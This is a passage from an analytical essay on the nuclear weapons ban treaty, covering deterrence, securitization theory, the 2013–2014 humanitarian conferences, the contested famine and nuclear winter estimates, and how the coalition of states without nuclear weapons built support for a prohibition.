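# The Humanitarian Initiative and the Nuclear Ban Treaty as a Challenge to Deterrence, and What They Suggest for Coalitions on AI Risk

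## Deterrence, the disarmament bargain and the idea of securitization

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), or ban treaty, forbids its members from making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. Governments without such weapons negotiated it, with support from the Red Cross and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of campaign groups. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, as Acheson points out in *Disarming deterrence and abolishing nuclear weapons*. The treaty's supporters argue that nuclear weapons endanger everyone, including people whose governments have nothing to do with them. The nuclear-armed states and their allies answer that the weapons keep them safe. Some governments and campaigners now want the world to see advanced artificial intelligence in a similar way, as a danger to humanity first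 and a national asset second, and they too face great powers that disagree.

### Who has the weapons, and what they are for

*Towards a Global Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Miller, 2024) lists nine states with operational nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Russia and the United States own most of the warheads. Israel has never confirmed that it has any.

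The main declared purpose of these arsenals is nuclear deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The reasoning is that a government considering a strike weighs the gains against the losses from retaliation, and has no reason to strike if its cities would be destroyed. This only works if the defender's weapons would survive a surprise attack, which is why several states keep some of theirs on submarines, and if the attacker believes the defender would really fire. Both governments also have to think clearly and have accurate information, possibly with only minutes to decide. Supporters of deterrence point out that nuclear-armed states have never fought an all-out war with each other. Some critics attribute part of that record to luck.

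A state can also use its nuclear threat to protect its allies. Under extended deterrence, the United States promises that an attack on an ally could bring American nuclear retaliation. Umbrella states are states without nuclear weapons that rely on such a promise. They include most members of NATO, as well as Japan, South Korea and Australia. *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) takes a critical position and describes this arrangement as national security widened to include a friendly group, still set against a threatening outsider.

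Extended deterrence is harder to believe than a threat to retaliate for an attack on one's own country. An American president who would retaliate for an attack on Chicago might not risk losing Chicago to defend Warsaw. This doubt is as old as the alliance's nuclear plans, and it has recently grown. Researchers at the LSE link current talk of a European nuclear deterrent to Russia's war against Ukraine and to uncertainty about the American commitment. Parke reports in *The Nuclear Weapon Ban Treaty in a fracturing global landscape* that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, has proposed extending France's deterrent to other countries. An umbrella state has no nuclear weapons of its own, but it would still have to give up its ally's nuclear protection to join a ban, and it may feel less secure than it did ten years ago.

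### The promise in Article VI

The older legal framework is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which took effect in 1970. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, which had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise about disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

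The disarmament promise is a single sentence, Article VI, which *Securing our Survival (SOS)*, a thesis on the anti-nuclear movement, quotes in full (Dalaqua, 2011). Each party undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on measures to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and to bring about nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament under strict international control.

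That wording gives governments a lot of discretion. It sets no deadline beyond "early", and it requires parties to negotiate but does not expressly require them to finish. The duty falls on every party, so a nuclear-weapon state can reply that others must first create the right conditions. The mention of general disarmament also allows a government to argue that nuclear cuts depend on conventional ones. In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, removed some of this discretion in an advisory opinion, which found a duty to pursue nuclear disarmament talks in good faith and to "bring to a conclusion" those talks.

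The UN General Assembly followed in the same year with a resolution calling for negotiations on a convention to prohibit and eliminate nuclear weapons. States put forward no concrete proposals, so experts from campaign organisations drafted a model convention, according to *Securing our Survival (SOS)* (Dalaqua, 2013), the journal article based on the thesis.

By 2010 many people in governments and campaign groups believed that the nuclear-weapon states were not keeping their side of the bargain. Dalaqua, writing close to the time, cites as evidence that these states kept deterrence in their military doctrines and went on modernising their weapons. Even under Barack Obama, the most vocal advocate of disarmament among their leaders, the United States was increasing the budget of its nuclear weapons complex. Obama also struggled to get the New START arms treaty with Russia through the Senate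 and lacked support there for the treaty banning nuclear tests.

This reading is somewhat harsh, since the Senate did approve New START in December 2010, and by then Washington and Moscow had scrapped most of their Cold War warheads. But a government can cut its arsenal by two thirds and still intend to keep the rest forever, and the other states objected to that intention.

Some of the doubt about deterrence came from people who had once run the system. In 2007 four former American officials, among them Henry Kissinger, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that relying on nuclear weapons for deterrence was becoming "increasingly hazardous and decreasingly effective". ICAN began its campaign the same year. It was still unclear what states without nuclear weapons could do beyond objecting. The Austrian diplomat Kmentt recalls in *The Humanitarian Initiative and the TPNW* that a prohibition emerged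 as the one concrete step such states could take by themselves.

### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Securitization theory, from international relations, helps to describe what those states were attempting. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, known as members of the Copenhagen School, set it out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Wæver had borrowed from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that saying certain sentences carries out an act, as when a person makes a promise by saying "I promise". Wæver thought that calling something a security problem works in much the same way. It changes how people treat the issue and gives the speaker a claim to powers that ordinary politics would not grant.

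Securitization means presenting something as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts exceptional measures against it. The securitizing actor is whoever makes the claim. The referent object is whatever the actor says is under threat and deserves protection, traditionally the state. The audience is the group whose agreement the actor needs. Exceptional measures are steps that the normal rules would forbid or delay. The actor nearly always argues that survival is at stake, that there is little time and that there is a way out, and can do so without using the word "security".

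The run-up to the 2003 Iraq war illustrates the elements of securitization. George W. Bush's administration was the securitizing actor, the safety of the United States was the main referent object, and Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, including a nuclear programme, were the threat. The audiences included Congress, which authorised the use of force, and the UN Security Council, which never did. The invasion went ahead, and Iraq turned out not to have the weapons.

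That outcome poses no problem for the theory, because Buzan and his co-authors study how people come to treat something as a threat, not whether the threat is real. Rita Floyd, a later theorist, objects that this leaves out what matters most morally, since only a real threat can justify emergency measures. Her objection matters less than usual in the nuclear case, because neither side denies that the weapons could destroy whole countries. They disagree about whether the weapons or the enemy should worry people more.

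A more damaging weakness is that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde never settle what makes securitization succeed, although they call an attempt only a "move" until it does. In some passages they require that the audience accept the claim and that exceptional measures follow, but elsewhere permission to break the normal rules is enough. Dalaqua counts this among the theory's most serious problems. It matters for the ban treaty because a large majority of governments accepted a claim about danger and the nuclear-armed governments did not, so whether the attempt succeeded depends on which audience one thinks counts.

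### Claims on behalf of humanity, and ways to oppose a security claim

Most securitization happens between states or comparable groups, which easily cast each other as threats. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) examines macrosecuritization, which is securitization on behalf of something larger than a state, such as a bloc of states or the human species. A powerful macrosecuritization incorporates smaller security concerns. During the Cold War, for instance, governments came to see local conflicts as parts of the contest between East and West.

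Buzan and Wæver's nuclear example is the movement against the bomb, which said that nuclear weapons threatened humanity's physical survival. Dalaqua quotes their judgement that it was a "durable and in some ways influential minority macrosecuritisation". The movement succeeded only in part. Governments came to treat the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries as a threat and built the NPT system to prevent it, but this suited the two superpowers, which wanted to keep their lead. Abolishing the existing weapons went against the superpowers' interests, and the campaigners failed to persuade them to do it.

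Desecuritization is the opposite process of moving an issue out of emergency terms and back into ordinary politics or law. Wæver generally preferred it because he thought politics works better with fewer emergencies. Buzan and Wæver called the end of the Cold War a massive case of it. Once Washington and Moscow stopped describing each other as mortal enemies, public fear of nuclear war faded too, although thousands of warheads remained. This was a mixed blessing for disarmament campaigners, because the pressure to get rid of the weapons fell along with the fear.

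Counter-securitization means making a rival security claim, that an accepted means of protection is itself the threat. In the 1980s, for example, NATO governments argued that new Soviet missiles endangered Western Europe, and they brought in American cruise and Pershing II missiles as protection. The women who camped outside the air base at Greenham Common in England also appealed to survival, but they argued that the cruise missiles there made their own country a target.

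"Counter-securitization" is an analysts' term that diplomats do not use to describe the ban treaty. *The Nuclear Ban Treaty*, a volume edited by Ramesh Thakur that includes a chapter by Kmentt, has "reframing" in its subtitle. Kmentt's closest term is "counternarrative", which he uses for what the treaty's opponents say about it.

No published work appears to apply the label to the treaty either, though several come close. Javadi's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* recommends "securitisation" to the treaty's supporters as one of three strategies for winning over the states that have not joined. Lewis-Jones's *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival* describes "competing" securitizations. Bourbeau and Vuori's *Security, Resilience, and Desecuritization* describes actors who resist a security claim by "emphasizing competing threats",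 which sounds like counter-securitization, but it classifies this as desecuritization. The line between the terms is not sharp, and which of them fits the ban treaty is open to dispute.

### Deterrence as a security claim

The language of survival was part of the case for nuclear deterrence before the ban's supporters used it. In *Toward a Securitization Theory of Deterrence*, the political scientist Lupovici (2019) argues that deterrence is itself a securitizing move. To justify it, a government must first present an enemy as an existential threat. It then asks its public to accept what Lupovici, in a passage quoted by Lewis-Jones, calls "two extraordinary measures": threatening the opponent with nuclear annihilation and exposing one's own population to the same fate.

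The less familiar half of deterrence is exposure to attack, which governments once wrote into law. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict their defences against each other's missiles. Each feared that if one side could shield its cities, it might be tempted to strike first, or the other would build more missiles. So both chose to leave most of their citizens undefended, which would look very strange in any other field of policy.

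A defender of deterrence could fairly reply that if an adversary already has missiles, a country's population is exposed whatever its government does, and disarming unilaterally would not remove the danger. Lupovici's point still holds, because it concerns how governments win acceptance for deterrence. It leaves open whether the policy is right, since an extraordinary measure can still be the best one available.

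Decades of repetition have also made this claim hard to recognise as a claim. Buzan and his co-authors noticed that a security claim can become so settled in institutions that nobody needs to argue for it. It persists through budgets, submarine patrols and alliance planning. Lewis-Jones infers that this makes deterrence unusually hard to undo, since there is no recent speech to take back. A challenger who talks about survival then sounds alarmist next to a professional-sounding official who plans for retaliation. Lupovici adds that a threat to deterrence can itself become a powerful tool for mobilising support. Once a public accepts that the arsenal keeps it alive, a government can present a proposal to ban the arsenal as a danger.

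### Sears on why claims for humanity fail

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations who died in 2023, asked why states so rarely take extraordinary action to protect humanity as a whole. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the abstract of his dissertation. He argued that the outcome depends on how the great powers understand the danger, because no world authority can speak or act for humanity. They may see it as a threat to humankind that they have a common interest in controlling, or as a question of national security, in which each power's greatest fear is that its rival will get ahead. When the national security view prevails, appeals on behalf of humanity tend to fail.

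Sears names three conditions that influence which story prevails: how stable the distribution of power is, how much influence each story's domestic supporters have over the government, and what political leaders believe about the threat. He tested the theory on the attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and artificial intelligence since 2014.

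In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch told the United Nations that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", and proposed an international authority over dangerous atomic activities. The United States would give up its bombs only once controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first. Each government could describe its position as the safe one for humanity, and each was also guarding against the other.

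The biological case went better, at least formally. Washington and Moscow agreed to a ban, so Sears's thesis allows for success when the great powers want the same thing. But the ban had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. Three cases are too few to establish a law, and all three concern what great powers did with a proposal. The nuclear ban treaty is a different kind of test for the theory, because the states making the claim for humanity stopped waiting for the great powers and went ahead without them.

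### From 2010 to 2026

- May 2010: The NPT's members, including the five nuclear-weapon states, express "deep concern" at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons, in wording that the Toda Peace Institute records as a consensus.
- 2013 to 2015: Three international conferences examine those consequences, and 159 states subscribe to a joint statement about them.
- July 2017: A UN conference adopts the ban treaty, which opens for signature in September.
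- 22 January 2021: The treaty enters into force. The UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs had backed it since its conclusion, according to IRSEM's *The TPNW Enters into Force*.
- December 2026: The treaty reaches its first review conference, with all nine nuclear-armed states still outside it.

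## The humanitarian case: what the conferences of 2013 and 2014 showed

The NPT's members voiced concern in 2010 about the humanitarian consequences of using nuclear weapons, but they had no forum for studying them. Norway, Mexico and Austria each hosted a conference for that purpose between March 2013 and December 2014, and invited doctors, climate scientists, relief planners and survivors to address governments. Each host wrote the conclusions alone, and delegations did not vote on the wording. The summaries therefore contain what the speakers presented and how the host interpreted it, and they do not commit any other government.

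### Oslo, March 2013: relief after a detonation

Delegations from 127 states came to Oslo, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chair's summary Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2013). Reaching Critical Will's *Historic global conference on humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons* (2013), a campaigners' release from the closing day, gave 132, but later accounts use the official figure. The NPT's five nuclear-weapon states stayed away. India and Pakistan attended all three conferences, according to Reif's *Nuclear Impact Meeting Is Largest Yet* (2015).

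Several umbrella states also took part, and Norway is one itself. Schmitt reports in *Impacts of Nuclear Weapons Use Discussed* that most governments at Oslo, including those of Germany, Turkey and India, said that only elimination could prevent the use of nuclear weapons. Germany and Turkey both had American nuclear bombs on their soil at the time, but this was fairly easy to say because it set no date for elimination.

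The Norwegian foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, concluded that the effects of a nuclear detonation would cross borders, and that past use and testing had shown how severe and lasting those effects are. He also thought it unlikely that any state or international body could deal adequately with the immediate emergency, and that it might be impossible to build the capacity to do so.

The point about relief came largely from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which had first-hand experience from Hiroshima. Fritz Bilfinger, its first delegate to reach the city, cabled on 29 August 1945 that eighty per cent of the hospitals were in ruins or badly damaged, and asked for bandages, burn ointment and blood plasma. His cable opens the ICRC's *Humanitarian assistance in response to the use of nuclear weapons* (2013), a briefing note from the month before the Oslo conference. The physicians'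 organisation IPPNW (2026) says the city lost 42 of its 45 hospitals.

Gregor Malich, an ICRC expert who attended the Oslo conference, said in the ICRC interview *No way to deliver assistance in the event of a nuclear explosion* that there was still no effective way to help the victims of such an explosion. He cited the organisation's 2009 assessment. He seems to have meant *International assistance for victims of use of nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons* (Coupland and Loye, 2009), although Coupland and Loye, both ICRC advisers, presented the conclusions as their own and not the organisation's.

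Coupland and Loye did not run an exercise. They listed eleven kinds of attack with nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons, rated each for probability and likely casualties, and discussed the ratings with experts. Nuclear weapons came out as low in probability and high in casualties. They then worked through what a relief organisation would have to do. Money could solve some of the problems, such as a lack of protective equipment, but others were harder:

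- The organisation would have to find out what had exploded and which areas were contaminated.
- It would need staff who were willing to go, since many humanitarian organisations cannot order people into danger, and its own safety rules might forbid the trip.
- Many survivors would need burns surgery or intensive care. Somebody would have to bring in whole hospitals quickly and keep them free of contamination.
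- A team that met contamination would probably use its protective gear to get out safely, and treat people later or at the edge of the area.

All this is untested expert judgement, but it has held up well. In 2014 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, studied the UN's relief agencies and reached a similar conclusion. No government has produced an adequate plan. Article 36's *Historic movement begins towards ban on nuclear weapons* (2013) reports that Britain said the details of its arrangements were confidential.

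However, the finding is only about adequate relief, and some help would still be possible. Fallout is most dangerous in the first day or so, and American emergency planners think many people would survive just by staying indoors. The Austrian hosts later accepted that preparation could reduce the harm.

### Nayarit, February 2014: soot, cooling and harvests

The Mexican conference drew 146 states, but the five nuclear-weapon states again did not attend. UN agencies, academics, former military officers and the London institute Chatham House presented evidence, according to a campaign release that the Indian coalition CNDP circulated.

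The evidence with the broadest implications concerned the climate. Soot from burning cities absorbs sunlight and heats the surrounding air, which makes the smoke rise. If the smoke reaches the stratosphere, where no rain can wash it out, it can dim the sun worldwide for years. Summers become colder, shorter and drier, and harvests fail.

In 2007 the climate scientists Alan Robock, Brian Toon and colleagues modelled a war in which India and Pakistan exploded 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs over each other's cities. They assumed that about five million tonnes of soot would reach the upper atmosphere, and found that the world would cool by about 1.25°C on average for several years. Other researchers used crop models to estimate that this weather would reduce American maize harvests by about a tenth over a decade.

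In December 2013 Ira Helfand of IPPNW concluded that such a war would put two billion people at risk of famine. He added together people who were already undernourished, people in countries that depend on imported food, and the population of China. He did not calculate how many of them would die.

The Mexican chair was more emphatic than Eide, who had called adequate relief unlikely. The Nayarit Conference's *Second Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2014) called the lack of relief capacity "a fact" and said that building such capacity "would not be possible". The evidence on relief had hardly changed in eleven months. The chair also warned that the risks were growing as more countries deployed more weapons at higher readiness. This was doubtful as a general claim in 2014, when the world had about 16,000 warheads, down from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, although some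 Asian arsenals were growing.

The chair ended by calling for a legally binding instrument and described Nayarit as "a point of no return". Many of the umbrella states present did not share the aim of a binding instrument.

### Vienna, December 2014: the chance of use, and the people it had already harmed

The Vienna conference was the largest, with 158 states. The United States and Britain came for the first time, and China sent an unofficial representative, as Reif reports. France and Russia stayed away. Austria widened the agenda to include the chance of a nuclear explosion as well as its effects.

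Much of the evidence on that chance came from *Too Close for Comfort*, which Patricia Lewis and three colleagues published at Chatham House in April 2014. They used declassified documents, interviews and other records to reconstruct 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when, in their judgement, nuclear weapons were nearly used. In September 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm and told his superiors so. In 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and the warning reached President Boris Yeltsin.

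Lewis and her colleagues concluded that individual judgement, sometimes against procedure, had prevented disaster more than once, and that the risk was higher than people had assumed. Their cases can't be used to calculate a probability, because some governments release far more records than others and nobody knows how many near misses remain secret. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais later reviewed the known episodes and argued that most had come much less close to disaster than their reputation suggests. A false alarm that an officer catches can count as a narrow escape or as a safeguard that worked. But the coalition needed only to show that the risk was above zero, and one convincing case is enough for that.

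Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki spoke at Vienna, as did people harmed by nuclear tests. Setsuko Thurlow was a 13-year-old schoolgirl in Hiroshima when the bomb fell. Sue Coleman-Haseldine, an Aboriginal Australian, was a small child when Britain tested its bombs in South Australia. Their testimony showed what happens to people when relief fails and how long the harm lasts, though it could not settle how likely a war is or how much the climate would cool. In 2015 the ICRC reported that Japanese Red Cross hospitals were still treating survivors for cancers that it attributed to the radiation.

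Estimates of the total harm from testing are less certain. IPPNW estimates around one million excess cancer deaths but does not explain the figure. Such calculations usually multiply very small doses by very large populations, so they depend heavily on the assumption that even a tiny dose does some harm.

In *Vienna Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2014), the Austrian chair concluded that even a low probability of an explosion is an unacceptable risk because the consequences would be catastrophic, and that only total elimination can remove the risk. The chair also stated that the risks increase over time, which is true of the cumulative risk even if the annual risk stays the same. If the chance of nuclear use is *p* every year, the chance of at least one use in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An annual chance of 0.1% comes to about 5% over 50 years, and an annual chance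 of 1% comes to about 39%. Nobody knows the real value of *p*, and it can fall as well as rise.

The reactions showed how widely governments accepted the evidence of harm. Representatives of 44 states warned that the risk of use would remain real as long as nuclear weapons existed, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear States Face Barrage of Criticism in Vienna* (2014). The Vatican withdrew its earlier acceptance of a minimal deterrent as a temporary measure. In the UK government's *UK intervention at the Vienna Conference* (2014), the British ambassador agreed that the consequences could be devastating and pointed out that the NPT's preamble had already recognised this in 1968. She said, "The question is what conclusions we draw," and Britain did not see the consequences as a reason to support a ban.

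Austria's summary, unlike Mexico's, did not call for negotiations. Austria put its own commitment in a separate national statement, which became the Humanitarian Pledge.

### How solid the famine estimates are

The best-known famine study appeared in 2022, after states had adopted the ban treaty. Lili Xia, Robock, Toon and colleagues ran six war scenarios through a climate model and then through models of crops and fisheries. Three of the six show the range:

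| War | Weapons | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In all three scenarios, far more people would go hungry than would die in the explosions, and most of them would live in countries outside the war. The figures in the last column depend on how people behave as well as on the weather. Xia and colleagues assumed that international food trade would stop and that farmers would not switch to hardier crops. Countries that kept trading or adapted quickly would lose fewer people. The main estimates also leave out a breakdown of fuel and fertiliser supplies, which would make things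 worse.

Campaigners do not always distinguish between the scenarios. On 3 December 2026 Kati Juva of IPPNW told the ban treaty's review conference that a war with "just a fraction" of today's weapons would expose billions of people to famine. She did not say whether she meant 100 weapons, 4,400 or some other fraction of the world's roughly 12,000, and the estimates for the 100-weapon and 4,400-weapon scenarios differ by a factor of about twenty.

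Critics mainly dispute the amount of soot. Xia and colleagues assumed a figure for it, as most climate studies of nuclear war do, and did not simulate the fires. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, modelled a burning city in detail. In their simulation, most of the soot stayed in the lower atmosphere, where rain would soon remove it, and the effect on the climate was small. Robock and colleagues replied that Reisner's team had chosen a thinly built area with little to burn and had stopped the simulation too early. In 2020 a team at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that the smoke stayed low when there was little to burn, but that with enough fuel the planet cooled for several years.

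Evidence from real fires is also mixed, and no recent fire has been comparable to a hundred burning cities. Before the Gulf War of 1991, some scientists warned that burning oil wells in Kuwait could disturb the climate far away, but the smoke stayed too low to do so. In 2017, however, smoke from Canadian forest fires reached the stratosphere and kept rising as the sun heated it, much as smoke does in the models.

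In 2025 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a study that Congress had ordered on the question. The committee traced the steps from the choice of targets to the effects on society and found large gaps in knowledge, particularly about how much would burn and how much soot would rise. It did not dismiss the danger, and it asked for better data and comparisons between models.

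Toon, who has worked on nuclear winter since the 1980s, also says that deaths from the environmental effects of nuclear war are hard to predict. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of his October 2026 lecture, reports that estimates of deaths in a nuclear war range from none to the Earth's whole population. He thinks environmental change and social breakdown could kill ten times as many people as the explosions.

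Newer work adds a different kind of harm, damage to the ozone layer. Le Page (2026) reports in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* that a team in Montreal found a relatively small nuclear war between the two countries could do as much of this damage as a larger one between the United States and Russia.

There is therefore good evidence that a nuclear war could cause a global famine, but not for how large the famine would be. The estimates for small wars are the most open to dispute. A government planning for its own population could reasonably take a one-in-five chance of such a famine almost as seriously as a certainty.

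### The UN's scientific panel

The UN last studied the effects of nuclear war in the 1980s. Ireland and New Zealand proposed a new study, and in December 2024 member states created an independent panel of 21 scientists to carry it out. The UN General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024) requires the panel to examine the physical and social effects of a nuclear war locally, regionally and across the planet, over days, weeks and decades. The panel can commission new modelling, and the Assembly will consider its final report in 2027.

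The UN General Assembly voted 136 to 3, with 29 abstentions, to create a panel to study the effects of nuclear war. France, Russia and Britain voted against, and China voted in favour. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan abstained. The United States abstained in committee in November and has no recorded vote in December. According to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024), France and Britain reportedly tried to persuade other NATO members to vote no, but none did. Germany, Italy, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia all voted for the panel. Many of the states that rely on American nuclear weapons therefore wanted to know more about what such weapons would do.

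Britain said it voted against the panel because the devastating consequences of nuclear war are already well known, according to The Guardian's *UK says it voted against UN nuclear war panel*. The effects of blast, burns and radiation are well known, but those on the climate and food supply are much less so, as the National Academies found a few months later.

The panel first met in September 2025, under the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto, and was still at work in November 2026, according to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026). Its members are supposed to be impartial, but one of them, the Nagasaki survivor and doctor Masao Tomonaga, said at the outset that he hoped to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", as Nation Thailand's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025) reports. His claim goes beyond the worst case in Xia and colleagues'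 study, and opponents of the panel will probably quote it if they dislike the report.

### Kmentt's argument from the security of bystanders

Alexander Kmentt, who ran the Vienna conference, later set out how the coalition got from this evidence to a right to act. In numbered steps, the argument of Kmentt runs roughly as follows:

1. Nuclear explosions would harm people in countries that have no part in the conflict.
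2. No government or relief organisation could help the victims adequately.
3. As long as nuclear weapons exist, somebody may use them, whether on purpose, through a miscalculation or by accident.
4. States without nuclear weapons therefore live with a danger that other states create and that they cannot control.
5. Protection from this danger is a security interest, and it counts as much as the security interests of the nuclear-armed states.
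6. The nuclear-armed states have been unable or unwilling to remove the danger.
7. The other states are therefore entitled to act themselves, by prohibiting the weapons.

The idea that nuclear weapons endanger everyone is much older than the conferences. *The Next Great Hope* (2016), a University of Birmingham lecture from a realist point of view, traces it to 1944, when the physicist Niels Bohr warned President Roosevelt of a "perpetual menace" to human security. The lecturer thought the new element was the attempt to turn a moral objection into an absolute rule of law. Kmentt's fifth step seems at least as important. States without nuclear weapons had usually asked for disarmament because the NPT promised it. In Kmentt's argument, they are defending their own security, which no government needs permission to do.

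He also treats the risk from all nine arsenals as a single danger. One leader may be more reckless than another, but a bystander is exposed to all of them, and to accidents. Nuclear-armed states and bystanders therefore disagree about how to reduce the risk. Nuclear-armed states mostly want to make deterrence more reliable by understanding each other's intentions better and managing crises. Bystanders want governments to take missiles off high alert, put weapons into storage and cut their number. An arsenal that takes days to prepare is less likely to be launched by mistake, but military planners worry that it will also frighten an enemy less.

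The argument is weakest where it moves from the effects of one explosion to the effects of a war. The finding that relief would fail is strong even for a single bomb on a city. Global cooling would take many burning cities, and more than 500 nuclear tests in the atmosphere did not cause it. So a critic can accept that relief would fail after one explosion and still doubt that distant countries would suffer much.

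Kmentt can answer this without the climate models. NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* argues that food, energy, trade and finance are now so closely linked that even a limited nuclear exchange could raise prices and knock out services far from the explosions. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raised the price of bread in Africa and the Middle East without the use of nuclear weapons.

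Having a right to act also does not mean that the chosen step will work. Someone who lives next to a dangerous factory may demand a say in how it runs, but closing it would not necessarily make the town safer. If deterrence prevents large wars, bystanders benefit too, since a conventional war between great powers would also hurt them. Kmentt wants governments to weigh the belief that deterrence prevents such wars against the knowledge that it can fail. Whether the evidence of harm tips that balance is a separate dispute.

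He also answers governments that say their own region is too dangerous for them to disarm. He points out that many states without nuclear weapons are in regions at least as dangerous, and that nobody accepts this as a reason for them to acquire the bomb.

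## Banning the weapons without their owners: how the coalition won a treaty

Kmentt argued that states without nuclear weapons had a right to prohibit them, but these states could not compel anyone to disarm or even to attend a negotiation. They won their treaty between 2010 and 2017 through modest steps, most of which required little more than a seat and a vote at the United Nations.

### One sentence in 2010

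The NPT's members review the treaty every five years, and by custom they adopt a final document only if nobody objects. At the 2010 review, a small group led by Austria, Mexico, Norway and Switzerland pressed for a sentence on humanitarian consequences, according to *The Diplomacy of Resistance* (Ritchie and Egeland, 2018). The final document included one, in which the members express concern about "any use" of nuclear weapons and reaffirm that every state must always comply with international humanitarian law, the rules on how wars may be fought (United Nations, 2010).

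The five nuclear-weapon states could have blocked this sentence, but it did not oblige them to do anything new, and opposing it would have meant explaining which nuclear explosions they considered acceptable. "Any use" covers one small bomb on a remote military base as well as an all-out war. Kanazaki (2010), in *Inhumanity of nuclear weapons is stated clearly in the Final Document*, reported from New York that each new draft had weakened the disarmament plan, so the humanitarian wording was one of the few things that supporters of abolition gained. Ritchie and Egeland think it gave them political cover to present bolder proposals as a response to something that everyone had accepted.

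The idea had come up over lunch in 2009 and 2010, when several people who had worked on the 2008 ban on cluster munitions met informally to talk about nuclear weapons. In Ritchie and Egeland's account, which draws partly on an interview with an unnamed official, they concluded that no technical proposal for disarmament, however clever, would get far as long as governments saw the weapons as legitimate, or even prestigious. The Red Cross also helped. Two weeks before the 2010 review began, the ICRC's president, Jakob Kellenberger, told diplomats in Geneva that the organisation found it difficult to see how any use of nuclear weapons could be lawful.

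### From 16 governments to 159

A joint statement is among the easiest steps in diplomacy, because one government drafts it, others add their names, and nobody outside the group can veto it. In May 2012 the Swiss ambassador read one out on behalf of 16 governments, which openDemocracy lists. Five more statements followed over the next three years.

| Date | Meeting | States | Read out by |
|---|---|---|---|
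| May 2012 | NPT preparatory meeting | 16 | Switzerland |
| October 2012 | UN General Assembly committee | 35 | Switzerland |
| April 2013 | NPT preparatory meeting | 80 | South Africa |
| October 2013 | UN General Assembly committee | 125 | New Zealand |
| October 2014 | UN General Assembly committee | 155 | New Zealand |
| April 2015 | NPT review conference | 159 | Austria |

Some counts of the states supporting these statements differ slightly. Fihn (2013), in *With or without them*, gave 77 for April 2013, but the text in *Documents Related to the Conferences on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a collection for diplomats, names 80. Ritchie and Egeland give 156 for the last statement, the number Tanaka (2015) had reported in advance in *Record-high 156 countries support NPT Review Conference statement on inhumanity*. Kurz (2015), *Joint Statement on the Humanitarian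 Consequences of Nuclear Weapons*, lists 159 in the version he delivered as Austria's foreign minister.

Joining became easier as the list of signatories grew, because a small state that might have hesitated to annoy Washington or Moscow on its own could sign along with its neighbours. By October 2014, all of Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean had signed (New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, 2015).

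The statements gained signatories partly because states had to agree to little. Signatories said that nobody should ever use nuclear weapons again "under any circumstances" and that only total elimination could guarantee this. The statements did not mention a ban treaty or set a date. Norway, Denmark, Iceland and Japan signed in 2015, although all four are umbrella states. The Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Record 159 countries agree on inhumanity of nuclear weapons in joint statement* (2015) notes that Japan opposed outlawing the weapons at the time.

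Two days after Kurz spoke, Australia read out a rival statement for 26 states, most of them in NATO. They too expressed humanitarian concern, but said that nuclear weapons could be eliminated only by working with the states that have them, and that there were "no short cuts". Finland, Georgia, Iceland and Japan signed both statements. The figure of 159 therefore measures how many governments shared the concern, but overstates how many wanted a prohibition.

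### The Humanitarian Pledge

A better measure came from the Humanitarian Pledge, which began as Austria's national statement at the Vienna conference. Austria promised to "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons". The gap was that treaties banned biological and chemical weapons outright, but not nuclear ones. Austria also promised to work with others to "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" nuclear weapons.

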